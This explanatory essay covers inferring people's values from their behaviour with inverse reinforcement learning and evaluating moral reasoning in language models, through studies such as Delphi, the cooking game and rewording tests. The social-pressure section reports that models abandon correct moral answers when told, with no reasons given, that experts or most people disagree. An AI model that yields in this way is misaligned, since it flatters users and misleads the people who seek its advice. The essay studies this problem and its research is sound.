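In the top row, Joan likes sharing and is moderately reliable at doing what she likes. In the middle row, she likes sharing twice as much but is less reliable. In the bottom row, she dislikes sharing and tends to do the opposite of what she wants. A machine that maximised her reward would always share in the first two cases and never in the third. Filming her for another ten years would make the 73% figure more precise but would not show which row is correct.

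Recording other choices helps to estimate the relative size of the reward. Suppose Joan also accepts a free coffee 88% of the time, which implies that her rationality multiplied by the reward is 2. If her rationality is the same in both choices and is positive, sharing is worth half as much to her as a coffee. If it is negative, she dislikes both. The builder can rule this out by assuming that people who accept coffee generally like it. That assumption is sensible, but it does not come from the recordings.

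Assuming that a person is equally rational in every setting can also be a mistake. In a noisy canteen, Joan might share only 60% of the time because she often fails to notice that her colleague has no food. A builder who kept β at 1 would conclude that sharing there is worth only 0.4 to her, and the machine would wrongly learn that people in canteens matter less.

### Kindness or an expected favour

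Joan may share partly because she expects her colleague to return the favour. Suppose sharing has an immediate reward of 0.4 and the favours she expects are worth another 0.6. The total is 1, so she again shares 73% of the time.

Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimate that would fit this behaviour without considering the future. It sets the reward for each action to the natural logarithm of how often the person takes it, so sharing gets ln 0.73 = −0.31 and keeping gets ln 0.27 = −1.31. The difference is still about 1, and the fit is perfect. But if the colleague is about to leave the company and cannot return favours, the true reward predicts that Joan will share 60% of the time, while the trivial one still predicts 73%.

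This is an example of a general ambiguity. Any reward function r can be replaced by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing the behaviour it predicts. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, E is the expected value, γ is how much the person discounts the future, and h is any function that gives each state a number. The added terms pay the person for entering a state and charge the same amount for leaving it, so they cancel out over time and no choice changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

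Changing the environment can remove this ambiguity, because rewards that previously cancelled out no longer do so once actions have different consequences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Filming Joan with colleagues who are about to leave would show how much of her sharing depends on expected favours. The proof still assumes that we know the rule connecting her rewards to her actions and what she expects to happen.

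People's expectations are hard to observe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of ambiguity from rewards to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given what an observer has seen. Joan might share because she values kindness, or because she wrongly believes that company policy requires it. An observer can distinguish the two explanations only by seeing whether she still shares after somebody corrects her.

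### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an ambiguity that remains even if the person is observed in more environments. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's reasoning, biases and forgetfulness. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every state, so p(R) = π. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows the whole policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward.

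They prove that the split is not unique, since for any reward function there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces Joan's behaviour regardless of the reward will fit any reward. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with valuing sharing, money or the colour of her lunchbox. Without further assumptions, whatever a machine does to try to serve her, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

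A planner that ignores the reward seems absurd, and scientists normally get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's other result is that this preference does not rescue the true split. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The table applies their argument to Joan, assuming that the states include every detail of each day and that the top row is true:

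| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan likes sharing but has lapses | Positive for sharing | Usually picks the better action | Share every day |
| Joan wants exactly what she does | 1 for whatever she did that day, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward | Copy her, lapses included |
| Joan wants nothing | 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour regardless | Anything |
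| Joan always defeats herself | −1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward | Do the opposite of what she did each day |
| Joan dislikes sharing but has the opposite of her usual aims | Negative for sharing | Usually picks the worse action | Never share |

The three middle rows are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour without explaining it. They are also about as short as a split can be. Every split has to reproduce Joan's policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A degenerate split is that program plus a few lines, such as "give 1 for doing this". The true split can therefore be at most slightly shorter than a degenerate one.

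Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is longer, because it must also specify which of Joan's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human error would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture supported by examples, but the last row of the table does not depend on it. Reversing the sign of the reward and of the planner barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

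The result depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol represents the true split, but they would already have to know that split.

Bayes' rule shows why the missing assumptions have to come from outside the data. Suppose a builder initially thinks that a Joan who likes sharing is 1,000 times as probable as one who dislikes it but acts against her own preferences. Both hypotheses predict every recording equally well, so after a million recordings the odds are still 1,000 to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, which arises here before anyone has asked whether Joan's values are good.

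People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They also cite evidence that the agreement has limits. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational.

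### Adding known biases

Since psychologists have documented many biases, a builder could include them in the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences along with biases such as short-sighted planning. Suppose Joan decides every morning to give £10 to a food bank but spends it on lunch instead. Mistakes are random under the exponential rule, so a builder using it would have to infer from her repeated choice that she prefers the lunch. If the model included temptation, the builder could infer that she values the donation more.

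Someone still has to decide that the morning plan expresses Joan's values and that the lunch is the mistake. The same record would fit if Joan valued good lunches and had brief attacks of guilt in the morning. Most people would find the first description more natural, but they would be relying on their own view of what a reasonable person wants.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that even a simple bias can be impossible to detect. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Imagine a volunteer who can cheer people up by visiting or by phoning, and whose visits succeed half the time. The volunteer recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The success rate of visits then appears to be

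1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%

If the volunteer misjudges phone calls in the same way, their choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased volunteer who has the same initial beliefs and lives where the true success rates match the ones the biased volunteer perceives. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which volunteer is biased. A builder who could measure how often visits really succeed could tell them apart, so recording the results of people's actions as well as the actions is worthwhile.

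Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. Suppose the observer makes a long run of visits fail. An unbiased volunteer will lose confidence in visiting and switch to phoning. A volunteer with strong confirmation bias, who dismisses failures because they already believe in visiting, will carry on. The test works if the volunteer is confident enough at the start. It cannot detect the bias of a volunteer who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because that person sees a run of failures just as an unbiased volunteer would.

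The test also assumes that both volunteers want their visits to succeed, so a builder can use it to identify a bias only after settling what the volunteers value. The builder would need a good reason to spoil a series of visits to lonely people, although the test could use a game instead.

Other researchers have asked how much harm a wrong planner does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and that researchers have tried both adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Learning the model does not get round the result of Mindermann and Armstrong, who mention one such project that starts by assuming people are close to rational, or trains on tasks where the rewards are already known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out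 exactly which errors several popular models can tolerate. It concludes that completely eliminating ambiguity and misspecification will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Other evidence and deliberate teaching

The builder could also ask Joan whether she likes sharing, or notice that she looks unhappy on days when she keeps her lunch to herself. This is useful evidence about her values, but words and expressions are behaviour too. A perverse Joan whose planner also governed her speech would say that she loves sharing. To use her answer, the builder has to assume that people usually know what they value and report it truthfully. That assumption is easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, although Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

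In some settings, a builder can reasonably assume what people want and use that to infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and from this inferred what servers believed about their chances of winning a game. With moral behaviour, a builder is usually uncertain about both what people want and what they believe.

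Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, used a known goal to learn unwritten norms. Their simulated agents crossed a grid, where each horizontal or vertical move subtracted 4 points and reaching the goal added 10. The program was given these numbers but not the penalties for entering certain squares or making certain moves, which it inferred from the agents' paths.

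Suppose a short path crosses a flower bed and takes two moves, costing 8 points, while a path around it takes four moves, costing 16. If people go around 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so with a rationality of 1 the penalty for crossing the flower bed must be about 10 points: 8 to cancel the extra moves and 2 to explain the preference. The known cost of walking fixes both the scale and the sign. But if some people go around because they enjoy the walk, the program will wrongly attribute their choice to respect for the flowers.

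Deliberate teaching could supply better evidence. A person who wants a machine to learn about sharing can choose informative examples, such as giving away half a sandwich when very hungry, and avoid acts with an obvious selfish motive. In a version of the method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work together and the person can teach. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that the machine learns values in this approach without an explicit account of what each one means.

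Teaching makes it easier to infer a person's values, since a good teacher demonstrates the cases that distinguish one possible reward from another. But the demonstrations alone cannot show whether the teacher holds the values being taught or the opposite ones. Someone who values sharing and teaches well gives the same lessons as someone who hates sharing and teaches the opposite of what they value. A designer can usually dismiss the second possibility, but must still assume that the first teacher understands their own values and is not presenting an idealised version of them. If the machine is meant to act on people's ideals, the idealised version may be the better one to learn.

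None of these replies removes the need for assumptions, but some assumptions are much safer than others. We can reasonably assume that tennis players want to win and that most people who help a stranger are not trying to do harm, but it is riskier to assume that every failure to help reflects a lack of concern.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the cooking-game experiment. The players, 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States, could pass onions to a second cook who had a harder kitchen. They did not know that this cook was a bot. It called for help whenever it walked past the shared counter empty-handed.

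Everyone played three rounds. In the first, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. In the second, players moved to the harder kitchen, where the bot gave onions to a randomly chosen half of them for one minute. In the third, players returned to the easier kitchen. Those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before.

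The two groups overlap widely. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores, was 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, so the difference of 0.10 between the averages is about 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino player would have shared more than a randomly chosen White player about 62% of the time. But both standard deviations are larger than the averages, so many players probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. A machine that used a group's average to predict how one member would behave would therefore predict poorly.

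Factors other than culture may also explain part of the difference. Women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers name gender and political leaning as other influences on players' behaviour. The measure also depends on how many soups a player delivers, so of two players who each give away one onion, the one who delivers two soups scores higher than the one who delivers four.

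The program learned a reward function for each group by the cycle described for Joan, training an agent to maximise each candidate reward. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. The first value is more than three times the second, but Latino players shared less than twice as much per soup as White players, so the learned rewards do not directly measure generosity.

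The difference between the two functions held in all six new kitchens the researchers tried, although sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three, more in two, and about the same number in one. The players used only the original kitchen, so this result does not show that either function predicted what people would do in the new layouts.

In the last test, an agent started with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2, and both had random expenses at each of 100 steps. The first agent also received a larger income. At each step it could keep its money or donate one unit. The agent with the reward learned from Latino players donated more often.

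The researchers linked onions to money by hand. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", and kept the learned values of 0.27 and 0.08. They also added a penalty for running out of money. An agent that gets more reward when the other agent has money will tend to donate more. The program therefore did not do the hardest part of applying a moral value to a new situation, which is recognising that giving away an onion and giving away money are both forms of generosity.

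No people took part in the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running it with Latino and White participants, and accept that if people's donations did not match the predictions, the agents would be misaligned with the cultures they were meant to represent. They mention research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local tradition of giving. Generosity with onions may not predict generosity with money, even within one culture.

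The ambiguities in Joan's case also apply to these players. Some may have shared because they cared about the other cook, some because the calls for help were distracting, and some because they expected help in return. All were paid the same however many soups they delivered, so those who shared lost only points. In the University of Washington's account of the study, senior author Rajesh Rao expects the approach to scale up with larger and more varied data. More varied situations would help separate these motives in a way that more rounds in the same kitchen would not.

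### Learning several values at once

The cooking game involved one moral value, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to learn several, along with how much weight each agent gives them. They divided the task into two stages because, in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, too many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If someone always chooses option A over B and C, any reward that ranks A first will fit, and the choices don't show whether B is better than C.

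In the first stage, the program learns what each value means from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Each comparison includes a number for how much better one sequence serves the value. In the second stage, the program uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight an agent gives each value from the agent's observed behaviour.

They tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building and balances professionalism (following good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving people whatever the consequences). Evacuating people from an intense fire serves proximity but may violate professionalism by putting the firefighter at risk. In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network and care to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

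The program learned the meanings well. The learned rewards ranked pairs of action sequences in the same order as the true ones more than 98% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld. In Firefighters it also recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. For an agent with weights of 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for proximity, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800. The learned functions predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs.

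The Roadworld results were less straightforward. The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly and predicted at least 95% of their preferences, but it sometimes got their weights wrong. The lowest accuracy was for this driver:

| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The program inferred that the driver cared about sustainability, but the driver did not. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time takes the same roads as one who wants to save both time and fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the right weight for each value when values are correlated in this way.

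The error would matter if the city opened a fast road that used a lot of fuel. Suppose the new road uses 5 units of fuel and takes 1 unit of time, while an old road uses 1 unit of fuel and takes 1.5 units of time. The two are equally comfortable, so comfort can be left out. The true weights give a weighted total of 0.67 for the new road and about 1.01 for the old one, so the driver would take the new road, which has the lower total. The learned weights give about 1.19 and 0.82, so a machine acting for the driver would take the old one.

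These conditions favoured the method. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, which is the way the program models choice, and the program received their exact behaviour instead of a limited sample of trips. The researchers also assumed that no agent wants to work against a value, which excludes the perverse explanations that Mindermann and Armstrong described. They have tested a similar approach on real data about single decisions, but not yet on people's behaviour over time.

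A builder who suspects that two values are correlated should look for occasions when they conflict. The builder can learn more about how a driver weighs fuel against time from one trip where the driver has to choose between saving one or the other than from a thousand trips on roads that save both.

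## Testing what the trained model has learned

Developers usually test a model by holding back part of the moral data, training on the rest, and counting how often the model's answers match those in the held-back part. A high score shows that the model can predict answers to questions like those it trained on, but it may not have learned what makes an act wrong.

One reason is that test cases often resemble training cases. If people have labelled "taking a colleague's lunch from the office fridge" as wrong in the training data, a model can copy that answer when the test asks about a flatmate's lunch. Another is that single words can give the answer away. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test descriptions contain a word such as "stealing" or "helping" that points to the correct verdict 98% of the time. A program that looked only for these words, and guessed on the other 100 descriptions, would score

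0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.2%

The same program would approve of helping a burglar.

### The Delphi experiment

Delphi had a score of about this size. Jiang and colleagues built its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, by merging four existing datasets into 1.7 million judgements:

| Dataset | Judgements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations and rules of thumb |
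| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts that may express prejudice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear verdict |

There are fewer than 1.7 million separate human opinions, because the researchers generated many of the examples from others. For instance, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new version as a statement to reject. They also turned statements into questions and varied the grammar, punctuation and capital letters. A builder who does this should keep all versions of a judgement together in either the training data or the test data, or the test will partly measure memory.

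Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, trained on general text. Further training on common-sense questions turned T5 into Unicorn. This stage matters for morals because, for example, judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that it is dangerous. Jiang and colleagues then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, or roughly four passes through the data. For each described act, the model learned to output a class (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase such as "it is rude".

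On held-out examples, Delphi's answers agreed with online workers' judgements 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading general language model when the team first presented Delphi in 2021, scored 60.2%. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 82.8%, closing more than two-thirds of the gap with Delphi. Much of its low score may therefore have come from a prompt that didn't make clear what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

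Delphi needed little of its training data to do well on this test. A version trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700, was right 86.9% of the time, and one trained on all of them was right 93.2% of the time. A thousand times more data roughly halved the errors. Most of the test questions must have been easy for a model that already had some common sense, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well Delphi handles the difficult ones.

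### Compound acts and explicit rules

Delphi did better than a program that looks for keywords. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labelled throwing a ball as acceptable, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind by adding details to simple acts, and Delphi was right 16.1 percentage points more often than GPT-3. When an added detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's output always changed in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time.

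Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, such as misjudging "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but condemned "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", which means the same thing. Its answers about customs were uneven too. It correctly said that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also said that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

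In the human-rights test for prejudice, Delphi was wrong on 1.3% of 8,094 statements. But the error rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" in the statements reduced the overall error rate to 0.2%. The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned the difference between how the world treats people and how it should treat them.

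In a 2025 journal paper, Delphi's developers combined it with explicit rules. The combined system rewrites the question in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges each version and part. Rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not deceive", provide a second set of verdicts. The system then searches for the set of verdicts that best avoids contradictions, giving more weight to Delphi's judgements of the whole act, and returns the majority verdict from that set. It gave a negative answer for the genocide example.

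The rules raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on difficult questions that users had sent to Delphi's public website, and lowered it by 2.0 points on ordinary questions from the Norm Bank. If p is the share of difficult questions, the two effects cancel out when

3.7p = 2.0(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.35

The combined system therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about a third of the questions are difficult. A developer might still prefer it, because a wrong answer about genocide is worse than several wrong answers about table manners. People can also see which rule or part of the question produced a verdict, and correct it.

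### What current models can do

GPT-3 is obsolete, so Delphi's lead over it does not show how well the models people use now would perform. Even GPT-4, which scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank without being given examples, is several generations old. Current models do much more than label acts, and researchers now test whether they can analyse a whole dilemma.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote free-form analyses of 100 of these dilemmas, they scored 68% to 72% against the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. The models' lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' lists and often included relevant points that the philosophers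 had left out. Zhu and Lazar conclude that critics have underestimated the models.

The result is good evidence that current models have learned which considerations matter. But the lists from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the expected points, although its free-form analyses scored only 54%. Either small models have learned nearly as much about morality as the largest ones, or a long list will include most of the expected points whichever model writes it. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from combining them into a sound answer.

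### Rewording that should not matter

A builder can also change the questions in ways that would reveal a shortcut. The simplest way is to reword a question without changing the moral facts. If a model condemns "reading your sister's diary without asking", it should also condemn "looking through your sister's private journal without her permission". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on language models that outscored people on ethics datasets, but whose verdicts the researchers could still reverse by rewording the cases.

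Even the names of the options can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models tens of thousands of dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website. They then relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else:

| Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% |
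| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% |

A model that chose at random between two options would change about 50% of its answers. The researchers ran the models with a setting that adds some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even with identical wording. The largest of the four models was the most stable, but all four are old, and current models may do better. Oh and Demberg also report that models were highly accurate across different wordings when the cases involved no real conflict. Like people, they were least consistent when the options were closely balanced.

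Oh and Demberg also found that a badly balanced test can make a model appear to have moral values. In an earlier researcher's version of these dilemmas, the option that counted as favouring pets over humans was labelled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to people in 75% of those dilemmas, without using any information about either.

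More recent models also respond to the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and four other models which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of seven principles, such as loyalty. They checked whether the answers fitted a consistent ranking. If a model treats cruelty as worse than betrayal, and betrayal as worse than unfairness, it should treat cruelty as worse than unfairness. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with no change in three of its six sets.

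This standard is demanding because a single swap between two of the seven principles counts as a change. The researchers also had the models answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. However, the experiment shows that averages can hide inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking much like most people's. For example, a model might pick cruelty as the worse of two wrongs 90% of the time when cruelty comes first and 30% when it comes second. Its average of 60% would suggest a mild tendency to judge cruelty worse, even though its answer depends mainly on the order.

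### A changed detail that should matter

A model could pass every rewording test by giving the same verdict on every question, so a builder also needs cases where one new detail changes the right answer. In the Delphi example, killing a bear is wrong, but killing one to save a child is acceptable. To check that the model isn't just responding to the word "save", the builder could also ask about killing a bear to save a parking space.

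The builder should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A program that approves of anything containing "save" gets one answer right in each such pair, so it scores 50% on single questions but zero on pairs.

Some of the details should be morally irrelevant, such as the colour of the bear. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted language models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

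### Unfamiliar cases

Most test questions, such as "A man finds a wallet and considers keeping the cash", contain almost nothing except the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to pick those facts out itself. Someone who finds a wallet in real life also notices the weather, the traffic and a message from a friend, and has to recognise that the wallet is what matters.

Kilov and colleagues compared these two kinds of case. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral scenarios from published research. They had to identify the relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses. Four of the six models did significantly better than the ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts, and no model did significantly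 worse than them on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios with irrelevant details and little moral language. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts, and none was significantly better. The researchers conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral abilities.

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues calculated scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model on this task in the second experiment, scored 0.35 below the ordinary people, so assessors would prefer its response

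1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 41% of the time

In the first experiment, the model scored 0.14 above the human responses, which corresponds to 53%. The researchers had chosen the best human response to each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give.

It isn't clear what caused the decline, because the second set of scenarios was both unpublished and more cluttered. The models may have remembered the published scenarios or struggled with the irrelevant details in the unpublished ones. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people in the second experiment, which suggests either that moral training doesn't help with this task or that the assessors could not recognise better answers. Assessors can also be prejudiced. Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which people were less likely to agree with a moral judgement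 if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment does not show how well current models would handle these scenarios. A builder can use the same method with any model, provided the cases are new. Published cases become less useful because later models may train on them.

### Social pressure

People who ask for moral advice often argue with the answer. A model that never changes its answer in response is as unsuitable as one that always does, so a builder should test it with both good and poor reasons to change. For example, if a model has advised someone not to read their sister's diary, "she has gone missing and the diary may show where she is" is a good reason to change that advice, while "most people would disagree with you" is a poor one.

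Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions about facts and morals, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer, but gave no reasons. Sometimes the claim pointed towards the correct answer and sometimes away from it:

| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure |
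|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models yielded to pressure more often when it pushed them towards the correct answer. On moral questions, they yielded about equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong. Asking them to reason first made them change both right and wrong answers more often, while telling them to judge independently reduced both kinds of change by nearly the same amount.

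These results have a serious weakness. Before any pressure, the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly, about the same as guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its right and wrong answers are two random halves of the same set, and pressure should affect both equally. The experiment therefore can't show that models are unable to tell good moral pressure from bad when they know the answer. The low score is also odd, since the questions came from ETHICS, and other researchers have found that even small models can label some of its everyday cases with over 90% accuracy.

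A more reliable finding is that the models changed more than a third of their answers without being given a reason. GPT-4o, one of the strongest of the nine, was much steadier than average, changing about 13% of its correct answers to moral questions. Most of the models were small or old, so a builder would have to repeat the test on the model they planned to use.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

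Few researchers have examined how models reach their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, and 28 (41%) checked whether verdicts were consistent. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification had led to the verdict.

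A builder can check whether a model's stated reason is the real one by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a model answers that borrowing a neighbour's ladder is wrong because the neighbour has not agreed. If the builder adds that the neighbour has agreed and the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or at least not the only one. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a related method that challenges each step of a model's argument with critical questions.

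In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three obstacles they identify to evaluating competence. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the problem, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral judgements also depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Finally, one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

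Haas and colleagues recommend testing for imitation as well as competence. A model that only imitates should do well on common dilemmas and badly on unusual ones that call for the same considerations.

### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

One could argue that only a model's behaviour matters, so if it gives acceptable answers in every test, there is no need to ask what produces them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a passenger left behind at night is no better off if the bus's decision was based on good reasons.

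People who can test a program on every possible case can rely on it whatever its method. MedEthEx, which advises health workers on patients who refuse treatment, has only 18 possible cases, so its users could check every answer before relying on it.

Testing on random cases is less convincing when new kinds of cases keep arriving. Suppose one driverless bus has learned to wait for anyone who runs towards the stop, and another has learned to wait for anyone who is trying to catch the bus. In the city centre, nearly everyone who is late runs, so the two buses behave identically in 1,000 random test cases and make no mistakes. The bus company can then be 95% confident that each bus would make mistakes in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But on a new route past a park and a hospital, the first bus waits for joggers who don't want to board and leaves without patients on crutches who are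 trying to catch it.

The company should have included joggers and people on crutches in its behavioural tests, but someone would first have had to think of them. Knowing that the bus responds to running would have suggested both. Haas and colleagues make a similar argument. According to an account by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they regard evidence of competence as probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably when many people use it.

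Competence doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. The second bus might have learned the right rule and still fail to notice a patient in the dark. Evidence of competence also comes largely from behaviour, in cases chosen to separate one explanation from another, so the practical disagreement is mostly about which cases to test. The example of the two buses supports choosing ones where a likely shortcut would give the wrong answer.

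### What a builder should be able to show

Before the bus company relies on its model, it should state where and when the bus will operate and test the model on new cases from that whole range. People who have not seen the training data should write or record these cases. The company should also compare how often the model errs with how often passengers contradict their own earlier answers, because this inconsistency limits how closely any model can match their answers.

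The company should report errors separately for different groups of passengers and for the most serious situations. To be 95% confident that the bus abandons fewer than 1% of people in danger, the company would need about 300 varied examples without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. It could stage many of these with actors or in a simulator.

The company should also set pass marks for the four kinds of test before it sees the results. The bus should make the same decision whether the latecomer wears a red coat or a blue one, and a different decision if the latecomer stops and waves it on. It should cope with a route it has never driven. It should not leave someone on crutches behind because a passenger shouts that everyone wants to leave, but it should change its decision if a passenger points out that the person is waiting for another bus. The company should repeat the tests whenever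 it updates the model.

Snoswell and colleagues would ask for four things: verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, adequate reasons for them, consistency across similar cases, and reasonable mistakes. A bus that waits 20 seconds for someone who turns out to be waving to a friend has made a reasonable mistake, which passengers can understand and the company can plan for. If the bus leaves a child behind because the child was walking, the company should take it off the road until it finds out what else the model has confused with wanting to catch a bus.
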